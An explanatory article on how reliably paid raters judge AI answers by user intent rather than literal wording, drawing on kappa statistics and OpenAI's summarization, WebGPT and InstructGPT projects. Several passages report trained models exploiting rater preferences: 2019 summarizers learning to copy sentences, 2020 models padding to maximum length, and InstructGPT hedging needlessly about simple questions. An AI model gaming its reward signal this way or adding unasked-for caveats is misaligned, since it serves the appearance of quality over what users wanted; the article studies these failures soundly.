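# How consistently contract raters apply guidance to judge by intent rather than literal wording

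## What raters are asked to infer, and how their consistency is measured

Contract raters are people whom AI companies pay, often through a staffing or data-labeling firm, to compare, rank or score the answers that AI models produce. Research papers also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. A company uses their judgments to score answers numerically, then trains its assistant to earn high scores. Raters work from written guidelines on what to reward, which often tell them to judge an answer by what the user evidently wanted, even when the user's literal words ask for something else. No published study appears to measure directly how reliably raters do this, and the agreement figures that companies publish cover something much broader.

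### The work and what it trains

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing AI systems that judge other AI systems, is a fair example of how raters work now. Fifteen annotators and a lead at the data-labeling company Toloka compared pairs of answers for it. Each annotator worked through five training examples, and the lead checked that they understood the task before they started. They then saw one item at a time, made up of an instruction and two responses, A and B. They looked up facts where needed, chose A, B or a tie on each criterion, and wrote down a reason. One criterion, which response completes the user's request, is easy to apply when the wording of the request matches the user's purpose, but harder when it doesn't.

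The usual way of turning such choices into an assistant appears in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine model answers to the same request. Every ranking yields a comparison for each possible pair, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. A second model, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a number. The difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

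probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the assistant learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage uses the reward model's scores in place of human labels.

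If raters share a habit of rewarding answers that satisfy the letter of a request but miss its point, the assistant will learn to write such answers. This is the main reason for telling raters to judge by intent. Another reason is that people write requests loosely, and some requests contain no instruction at all. Ouyang and colleagues mention prompts that consist of two stories about frogs, where the user wants a third. A rater who refused to guess at the purpose of such a prompt would have no basis for judging the answer. OpenAI therefore asked its raters to infer what the user meant, and to skip a request whose task was very unclear.

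### A request with two readings

Suppose someone writes, "Give me a dinner I can make using only eggs, spinach, an onion and cheddar." Answer A is a bake made from only those four ingredients, with no added fat or salt. Answer B is an omelette made from the same four ingredients, fried in butter and seasoned with salt and pepper.

Answer A is better on a literal reading, because the user wrote "only" and B uses butter. B is better on the intended reading, which judges an answer by what the user evidently wanted. The user was probably listing what was in the fridge, and most people also have butter and salt.

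This is a divergent item, meaning a rating task in which the literal and the intended reading favor different answers. In most tasks, the two readings favor the same answer. If answer A were a recipe for roast chicken, both readings would reject it, and no one could tell from a rater's choice which reading she was using. The share of divergent items in real rating work is unknown, and it surely varies with the kind of request.

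### Consistent with whom

A rater can be consistent with other raters, with the people who wrote the guidelines, or with the person who asked. The dinner request shows how a rater can agree with one of these but not another.

Rater–rater agreement is how often two raters make the same choice on the same item. Papers report it more than any other figure because it requires only a second rater. But two raters who both wrongly pick the dry bake agree perfectly. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) warn that good agreement cannot guarantee a correct result, since two observers may share a prejudice. They recommend using more than two annotators, partly to reduce the risk that all of them share an unusual reading of the guidelines. Adding raters helps when one person has misunderstood the guidelines, but much less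 if most people default to literal reading when they are in a hurry, because the third rater will probably do the same.

Rater–researcher agreement is how often a rater's choice matches that of the researchers who wrote the guidelines. It is the better measure of whether raters apply guidance as intended, but it is imperfect because researchers disagree among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, two researchers made the same choice 73% of the time, give or take four points. Raters can't reasonably be expected to match a researcher much more often than another researcher does.

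Raters can agree with the researchers and still misread the user. If the person who asked really had only four ingredients, A was the right answer, and the researchers who preferred B were wrong, along with every rater who followed them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts, so what a rater took a user to mean could differ from what the user meant. A related task suggests that the gap can be wide. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside annotators labeled the emotions in posts whose writers had already labeled their own. Agreement between annotators and writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Those figures can't be applied to choosing between two recipes, because the annotators were picking emotions from a list of 27, but recovering someone's meaning from the text alone is probably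 difficult in both tasks.

Some projects give raters an interpretation in advance. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters see the search query, the candidate answers, and an analysis of the searcher's intent written by the model being trained. This should make raters agree more often, but part of that agreement would come from reading the same analysis, which could be wrong about the searcher.

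### Kappa, and how it misleads

Raw agreement has an obvious weakness, which is that people who choose at random also agree some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. In the form that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives in a recent guide to such measures, it is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

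The numerator is how much the two raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A negative value means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One uses the label "statement" 40 times and the other 30 times. If they had applied their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "statement" for 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of utterances and "request" for 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

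When nearly every item gets the same label, correcting for chance can make kappa low even though raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of whether assistants know when to set a remembered preference aside, had two annotators check a sample of 200 pairs of situations. One question was whether each pair made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.

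One annotator accepted everything, so the two agreed exactly as often as the other accepted, which was 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement was therefore also 99.5%, and kappa was zero because its numerator is observed agreement minus chance agreement. On another question, whether the stored preference should guide the answer in a given situation, the same two people agreed slightly less often, 99.25% of the time, but kappa was 0.985. The benchmark is designed so that "yes" is right for about half the situations and "no" for the rest, so the annotators had many chances to disagree and rarely did. On a third question, whether the request was natural and answerable, one annotator objected to three of the 400 situations and the other to six different ones. Agreement was 97.75% and kappa was −0.010.

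This happens in other settings too. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomized individuals or whole communities. Almost all had randomized individuals. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Such low values are still informative. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of items given that label by one rater that the other rater also gave it. If two raters can't agree on the rare cases, their agreement on the rest may only mean that both chose the common label almost every time.

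Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. This problem mostly disappears when raters compare two answers in shuffled order, because A and B each win about half the time. Chance agreement is then near 50%, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. The problem returns when raters tick boxes for rare faults, as OpenAI's raters did when they marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction. Another limitation matters more for measuring literal reading. Kappa corrects for rare labels, but items where the literal and intended readings favor different answers are rare items with ordinary A or B labels, so kappa doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

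### What a headline figure can hide

Suppose 10% of a project's items are divergent. A careful rater who always looks for the intended reading matches the researchers 75% of the time on every kind of item. A second rater is just as careful but always reads literally. She also matches the researchers 75% of the time on ordinary items, because both readings favor the same answer. On divergent items, she picks the answer favored by the literal reading 75% of the time, so she matches the researchers only 25% of the time.

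| | Ordinary items (90%) | Divergent items (10%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rater who always reads literally | 75% | 25% | 70% |

The literal rater's overall figure is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. Ignoring the guideline every time it made a difference lowered her figure by only five points.

Seventy-five percent is plausible for a careful rater, though it may seem low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were reporting their own preferences and did not have to infer anyone else's intentions.

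The example assumes that there are two options and no ties, that the researchers choose by the intended reading, that the literal rater makes mistakes exactly as often as the careful one, and that the careful rater does as well on divergent items as on ordinary ones. The last assumption is probably generous, since divergent items are harder. If the careful rater matched the researchers on 65% of them and the literal rater on 35%, the gap would shrink to three points. A rater who reads literally only half the time would lose two and a half points instead of five. In general, the gap is the share of divergent items, times the share of those that the rater reads literally, times one less than twice the ordinary match rate. The 10% share of divergent items is invented, and the result depends on it. If the share were 30%, the gap would be 15 points and hard to miss.

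A five-point drop in agreement is about the size of many error margins. If researchers check a single rater on 300 comparisons and find 75% agreement, the 95% margin is roughly five points either way; on 100 comparisons it is more than eight. The margin on the researchers' agreement with each other, quoted above, was four points. Large pooled samples have narrower margins. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, plus or minus 1.3. Researchers could easily detect a five-point drop with margins that narrow.

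No one knows what the match rate would have been without any literal reading. Those two groups of raters already differ by almost five points. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists agreement figures between 63.0% and 77.3% for three earlier projects. In the paper's own project, agreement rose from 57.3% to 73.2% between two rounds, after the researchers invited back only the 8% of raters with the best tutorial scores and raised the pay. With this much variation, a match rate of 70% could come from a rater who reads literally or from one who is slightly careless about everything.

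Agreement between raters is even worse at detecting literal reading. Because the raters in each pair apply the same standard, two who always read literally will agree with each other just as often as two careful ones, and the five-point gap disappears.

### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

An effect too small to see in the headline figure can still matter, depending on the kind of error behind it. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this with artificial data whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples, and tested it on 1,000 more, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When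 the errors came from overusing one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score against the corrupted labels then overstated its real performance, in some conditions even at a kappa above 0.8, which the field commonly took as a sign of good data.

Their simulation had a single feature and five labels, and it did not involve preferences between answers. Still, literal reading is clearly an error of the second kind, because it always pushes choices in the same direction and occurs with recognizable features of the request, such as the word "only". If every rater on the project in the table read literally, about three quarters of the choices on divergent items would favor the literal answer, and a reward model that learned the majority choice would score that answer higher on nearly all of those items. Careful raters would make as many mistakes, but the mistakes would be scattered,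 and the reward model would score the omelette higher. The two projects would report the same rater–rater agreement, but their assistants would behave in opposite ways on a tenth of requests.

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can hide differences between kinds of items, as Artstein also argues in a separate chapter on annotator agreement, so each kind should be counted separately. Here, 20 divergent items would usually be enough to tell the two raters apart, because the careful rater should match the researchers on about 15 and the literal rater on about five. But if one comparison in ten is divergent, someone would have to sort through about 200 to find those 20 and decide what the user meant in each, which is the same judgment the raters are asked to make.

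## OpenAI's summarization projects of 2019 and 2020: the same task under loose and close supervision

Without a count of divergent items, the best evidence comes from a task OpenAI gave raters twice. In 2019 it paid them to pick the best summary of a Reddit post or news article and supervised them loosely. The resulting models mostly copied sentences. In 2020 it set nearly the same task, but explained its own choices to the raters and stayed in close contact with them. This time the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

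### What the 2019 raters rewarded

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on choices made by raters from the data-labeling company Scale AI. The raters read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected about 60,000 choices for Reddit posts and about as many for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

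The written guidelines were a few lines long. They defined a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own. A bad summary includes information that isn't in the text or, for news, quotations that don't appear there word for word. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

A rater can check a summary for outside information just by comparing it with the post, but to judge whether it is useful, she has to think about who would read it and why. A summary made of sentences copied from the post will always pass the first check, even if it misses the point of the post. The guidelines did not mention copying.

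The models learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They copied selectively. The Reddit model opened its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with "hi" or a similar greeting. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers", but noted that GPT-2 skipped greetings before any training on raters' choices, so the raters may not have caused that behavior.

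For each pair of systems, the researchers had three raters vote on each of 1,024 texts. The raters preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred a summary made without AI, by copying the first three sentences of the text, to the human-written one 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They even slightly preferred these copied sentences to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

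### Did the raters take a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries did so in only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. A conscientious rater who penalized made-up information would therefore have chosen a lot of copied text. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), favors this explanation, saying that raters preferred copied sentences because "we'd only asked them to ensure accuracy". That leaves out part of the guidelines, which also asked for usefulness and the important points.

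The other explanation is that the raters took a shortcut. Checking for copying is quick, so a rater who mostly does that can get through more items. Ziegler and colleagues thought accuracy alone could not explain why raters so strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Adding a line about copying could have worked if raters were faithfully applying the guidelines, but if they were looking for the fastest defensible choice, they might only have switched to the next-fastest check.

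For news, later evidence weakens the case that the 2019 raters were taking a shortcut. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that their closely supervised raters also preferred the opening sentences, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Much of the gap came from length, since the openings were about 50% longer, but a small advantage remained after adjusting for it. The researchers then examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters favored the opening by three points or more. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, probably because news editors had written it for people who had already seen the headline. Ten of the summaries contained information that wasn't in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged reasonably. A careful reader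 could therefore have made most of the 2019 raters' choices on news too.

That defense works less well for Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues report that their own raters judged simple copying methods poorly there. A reward model trained on those raters' choices scored the human-written summary above the post's first three sentences 56% of the time, and a smaller one did so 63% of the time, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences 97% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the data. The 2020 project kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or very roughly 18 to 36 words, and the shortest ones it discarded were usually poor. This filter is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

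The 2019 agreement figures are also weakly consistent with raters taking a shortcut by looking for copied sentences. After the project, two researchers labeled 100 questions from each of two tasks, all of which five raters had already answered. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, and the other was choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where the shortcut would not help.

| How often they picked the same option out of four | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
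|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

On story continuations, raters matched the researchers somewhat more often than they matched each other. On summaries, they matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, which is what one would expect if many raters shared a standard that the researchers did not. But the eight-point difference on summaries is only about one and a half times its standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and raters, but its table shows that those are the rates between raters.)

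Some raters probably used copying as a shortcut on Reddit posts. The number is unknown, because nobody recorded how raters reached their choices or how long they spent on each. Ziegler and colleagues write in their abstract only that the models "may be exploiting" raters' reliance on simple heuristics. Even so, their study is the clearest published case of raters apparently checking a summary against the text instead of judging whether it served its purpose.

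### Why OpenAI found out late

The 2019 project needed raters' answers quickly because Ziegler and colleagues believed at first that they had to collect choices while the model was training, so that raters always judged its latest summaries. They retrained the reward model 19 times over a run, kept a queue of about 1,000 questions for the raters, and paused training whenever labels ran short. Scale had to change its usual quality checks to keep up. Even the experiments that didn't need fast answers had to meet the same speed requirement.

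Scale checked its freelancers by mixing in gold items, which are tasks with an answer fixed in advance, and removing people who did badly on them. But it took most of those answers from questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and only sometimes compared them with answers from the researchers. Such a test would fail a freelancer who clicked at random, but it would pass one who checked for copying if the trusted raters also checked for copying.

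By the time Scale identified a poor worker, Ziegler and colleagues might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's choices. They often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

The task made poor work hard to spot. Two researchers trying to apply the same standard picked different summaries about four times in ten, so a rater who disagreed with a researcher had not necessarily made a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing between summaries with different faults. Two people may agree that both faults exist even if they disagree about which is worse.

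### Close supervision in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, tried to fix this mismatch. They stopped collecting raters' choices while the model was training and instead sent raters large batches, which gave everyone time to check the work. They also changed how they taught raters the task.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and talked through disagreements with them before writing guidelines for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of items. On some items, they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

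In the main work, raters read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they had disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or at office hours, and they sometimes discussed difficult cases with a researcher by video. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. It also repeated one type of comparison in most batches to check whether their standards were drifting.

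The guidelines now put purpose first, describing a good summary as a shorter text meant to serve the same purpose as the original. They listed six qualities in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rule for trading these off, and said raters would learn to do so through practice and feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about trying on dresses without her mother, afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and struggling to organize her bridal party. Summary A says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. Summary B says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues consider A inaccurate, because she never says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. A rater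 who looks only for unsupported statements has to choose B, while one who gives most weight to the essence of the post, as the guidelines ask, would probably choose A. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example from ten on which raters had disagreed, so the split isn't typical, but it shows that careful teaching did not settle every conflict between accuracy and purpose.

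### How much agreement improved

When both summaries came from the same model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. The table uses kappa to compare them with the 2019 figures because chance agreement is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

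| Reddit summaries | 2019, four options | Kappa | 2020, two options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier or less subjective. But agreement between researchers and raters tripled, and in 2020, unlike in 2019, raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other.

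The 77% comes from the comparisons that the researchers had labeled most. Stiennon and colleagues estimate a rate of 73%, give or take three points, across the whole training set. The rate ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

It may seem odd that raters matched a researcher more often than another researcher did. The gap is within the margin of error, but it needn't be an error at all. Suppose every comparison has a better summary, and each researcher independently finds it with the same probability r. Two researchers then agree with probability

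r² + (1 − r)²

which equals 73% when r is about 84%. A perfect rater, who always found the better summary, would match a given researcher 84% of the time. Now suppose instead that researchers always agree on the clear comparisons and in effect toss a coin on the rest. The perfect rater would then match them only 73% of the time, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The real ceiling probably lies somewhere between 73% and 84%.

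Raters at 77% could therefore be doing as well as anyone could, or they could be seven points short. That gap could still include the earlier example's five-point loss from always reading literally.

A majority vote among raters helps narrow this down, since it removes only the mistakes they don't share. On the same set of comparisons, the majority choice of three or more raters matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time (±3 points), which is the top of the range. If all the raters had read literally on a tenth of the items, their vote could have reached only about 77%. This suggests that most of their remaining mistakes were individual. The evidence isn't decisive, since on a broader sample of the training data, which included harder comparisons, using three raters raised agreement only from 72% to 77%.

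Agreement between researchers also varied. It ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may be due to politeness or deference, but much of the original disagreement can't have been a matter of taste if a conversation could remove it. Researcher–researcher agreement is an upper limit only for people who work separately, and the 2020 raters did not do so entirely, since they had explanations, a chat room and office hours.

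Dropping the weaker raters did not improve the reward model. Neither did dropping the choices that raters were least sure of, which were less useful than confident ones but still helped. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which random mistakes did little harm. It also means that filtering raters by their agreement rate is a poor substitute for teaching them the right standard.

### Whether the raters still rewarded copying

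Stiennon and colleagues also measured how much each summary copied from the post by counting overlapping pairs of words. Raters no longer favored copying more than the researchers did. When two summaries from the same model differed in how much they copied, researchers chose the one with more copying 62% of the time (±4 points), and raters chose it 58% of the time (±1 point).

Training on their choices did not produce a model that copies, either. The share of overlapping word pairs went from 49% to 53% in the smaller model and from 49% to 46% in the larger one. Better raters may be only part of the reason, because the 2020 models had already learned to imitate human-written summaries before training on raters' choices. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had trained a model from that same starting point with the loosely supervised raters, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit.

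The 2020 raters had a different preference that a model could exploit. According to OpenAI's own paper on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's lead over human-written summaries by about five points, but raters still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

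Preferring longer summaries may be reasonable, since they cover more of the post, and the researchers favored them about as often as the raters did. But the reward model favored length more strongly than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

OpenAI dealt with length directly in its next summarization project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Many of the same raters judged summaries of novels, after similar training. The guidelines asked them to imagine that each summary had a word budget and to decide which one had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their ratings. The guidelines also asked for larger arcs and themes where possible, instead of a list of events.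 Raters who had read the whole book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better. On intermediate steps, where raters judged summaries of other summaries, they agreed less often when the text they worked from was incoherent.

### The same approach on a different task

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested whether close supervision would work beyond summaries. Their raters compared answers from an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited its sources. The researchers gave prospective raters a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They paid by the hour, and a single comparison took about ten minutes. The researchers and every rater completed the same set of about 100 comparisons. Raters matched researchers 74% of the time and each other 73% of the time. Unlike the summary project, this one counted half an agreement when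 one person called two answers equally good and the other preferred one.

These figures are close to those for summaries, even though the raters had to judge long answers on unfamiliar subjects. One reason may be that Nakano and colleagues deliberately made the judgment easier by asking raters whether a claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable citation, rather than whether it was true. They expected this to make raters more consistent, but warned that it would also reward a model for picking sources that raters find convincing, even when those sources misrepresent the evidence. High agreement on this task partly reflects how easy the criterion was to check, and raters could reach it without agreeing about which answer would serve the person who asked.

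Nakano and colleagues hired a separate group, with much shorter instructions, to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. If a question was ambiguous, these raters were to use the interpretation they thought most likely, such as reading a post titled "Magnets" as "explain magnets". This instruction comes much closer to asking raters to infer intent, but the 74% and 73% come from the group with the detailed instructions.

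### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

Closer supervision probably accounts for most of the jump in agreement, but OpenAI changed many other things at the same time. Raters chose between two summaries instead of four, so they had fewer faults to weigh against each other. Scale supplied all the raters in 2019, while in 2020 OpenAI also used raters from the freelancing site Upwork and another labeling company, Lionbridge. The summaries came from better models, the guidelines were longer and put purpose first, and the deadlines were looser. Kappa adjusts for the number of options but not for these other changes.

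The 2020 study doesn't show how much of the agreement came from each of two parts of supervision, teaching raters and selecting them. Stiennon and colleagues explained their choices to raters, but they also turned away applicants who didn't agree with them enough and fired the lowest performers. Agreement would also have risen if they had taught raters nothing and kept only those who happened to share their taste. A fair test would have assigned raters at random to different amounts of feedback and kept all of them.

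The 2020 training data also took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' time, all spent on one kind of task. Raters could learn what OpenAI wanted from a summary of a Reddit post by seeing the same sort of decision explained repeatedly. A general assistant receives requests for recipes, code, legal advice and stories, and its raters may never see the same kind of request twice.

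## InstructGPT: guidelines that asked for the question the user meant

OpenAI took on that wider range of requests in the InstructGPT project. Its raters mostly judged answers to requests that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and others were for facts, ideas or a translation. The project is the best-documented case of a company telling raters to judge answers by what the user meant, because Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from the guidelines, their method for choosing raters, and figures on how often the raters agreed.

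### Two rules that can conflict

According to the guidelines, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. One listed example is "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". The same list tells raters to mark down answers that assume extra context, unless the task implies it. For example, if a user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the answer shouldn't say that the user is busy this time but free next weekend, because the user never said so. But the answer can make up a context if the user asks for an email to Socrates.

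Under the first rule, raters reward an answer for supplying things the user didn't write, and under the second they penalize it for doing so. A rater can't tell which rule applies from the wording of the two email requests, since both ask for an email and neither says what should be in it. She has to realize that the pasted email probably came from a real person who will act on the reply, and that nobody will send the email to Socrates.

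The earlier dinner request shows how the rules can conflict. Under the first rule, a rater could prefer the omelette fried in butter, but under the second she could reject it for assuming that the user has butter. The second rule makes an exception for facts about the world, which might or might not cover what a typical kitchen contains. A rater who habitually reads literally could therefore defend most of her choices by citing the guidelines.

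Some requests were even harder to judge. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues made up to resemble real requests, the user asks the model to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results. InstructGPT couldn't search the web, so it could admit this, describe cowboys from memory, or invent a page of search results. The invented page looks most like what the user asked for, but it would be untruthful and so ruled out under the guidelines. Choosing between the other two depends on whether the user wanted links or information. In borderline cases, raters were supposed to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This works well if the rater would have meant the same thing by the request as the user did.

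OpenAI limited how much guessing it asked raters to do. Early in the project, raters marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. They kept the instruction to infer intent, even though it calls for similar speculation and raters could not see where a request had come from.

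### How OpenAI chose the raters

OpenAI found candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and selected about 40 of them using four criteria:

1. Candidates flagged requests and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same customer request by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings.
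3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive requests that needed careful handling. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it wanted a team that could cover many areas between them.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

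Only the ranking test had much to do with reading requests as the user meant them, and it was probably not sensitive enough to detect a rater who read them literally. In the earlier example, always reading literally lowered a rater's agreement by only five points. Such a candidate could easily pass a soft cutoff of 75%, unless the test was very long or contained many items where the literal and intended readings differed.

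After hiring the raters, OpenAI trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It kept the team small partly to make this contact easier. Raters in the 2020 summary project were supervised in a similarly close way, but OpenAI now had to explain a much wider variety of requests.

### What the agreement figures leave out

The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers, but without the screening test, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model's answers as much. Raters in this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

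Surprisingly, the unscreened raters agreed more often, by too wide a margin to put down to chance. They may have had easier comparisons. If they worked only on evaluations, they often compared answers from models of very different quality, whereas most of the training comparisons were between answers from similar models. The screening also selected for sensitivity to harmful content, which needn't make people agree about anything else. The unscreened raters may also have agreed more because they relied on simpler checks, including literal ones. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

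In another test, the researchers split raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, so the raters evidently shared a standard across groups. They could have been judging by intent, by literal wording or by a mixture, since the two favor the same answer on most requests.

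Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how often raters agreed with the researchers during the main work, as opposed to the screening test. For comparison, they cite the 73% agreement between researchers on the earlier summary project, but that task was different and much narrower. They also did not publish separate agreement figures for indirect or mis-asked requests.

OpenAI had collected much of what it needed for such a breakdown. Raters marked 7.9% of requests in the test set as having unclear intent, or about 250 if they checked all 3,196. Unclear requests are not necessarily divergent, however, and the dinner request might seem clear to both a literal reader and a careful one who understood it differently. Requests with explicit constraints such as "only" would be a better place to look. Leaving aside constraints about safety, these made up 26.3% of the requests used to train the reward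 model.

For each answer, raters also recorded separately whether it failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied any constraint in the request. The buttery omelette breaks the constraint but arguably follows the instruction. Researchers could have found pairs in which only one answer satisfied the constraint, then counted how often raters preferred the answer that didn't. Someone would still have had to decide what each user meant, but finding cases where intent and literal wording differed would have taken much less searching.

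### One person's reading of each request

To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so usually nobody could tell whether a second rater would have understood the request differently.

The ranking method magnified the effect of a misreading, because every comparison from one ranking depended on the same rater's understanding of what the user wanted. Suppose a rater ranks nine answers to the dinner request, five that use only the four ingredients and four that add butter. A strictly literal rater would put all five above the other four, so 20 of the 36 comparisons would favor the literal answer. Ouyang and colleagues note that comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and they processed each ranking as a unit to keep the reward model from overfitting. This could not correct a rater's misunderstanding of the request.

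With 33,000 requests in the training set, one unusual rater would probably have done little harm, unlike a habit that many raters shared.

### Rewarding doubt where there was little to doubt

InstructGPT's hedging is OpenAI's clearest sign that raters may have applied a guideline more broadly than intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this habit came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. Raters may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model then learned that preference.

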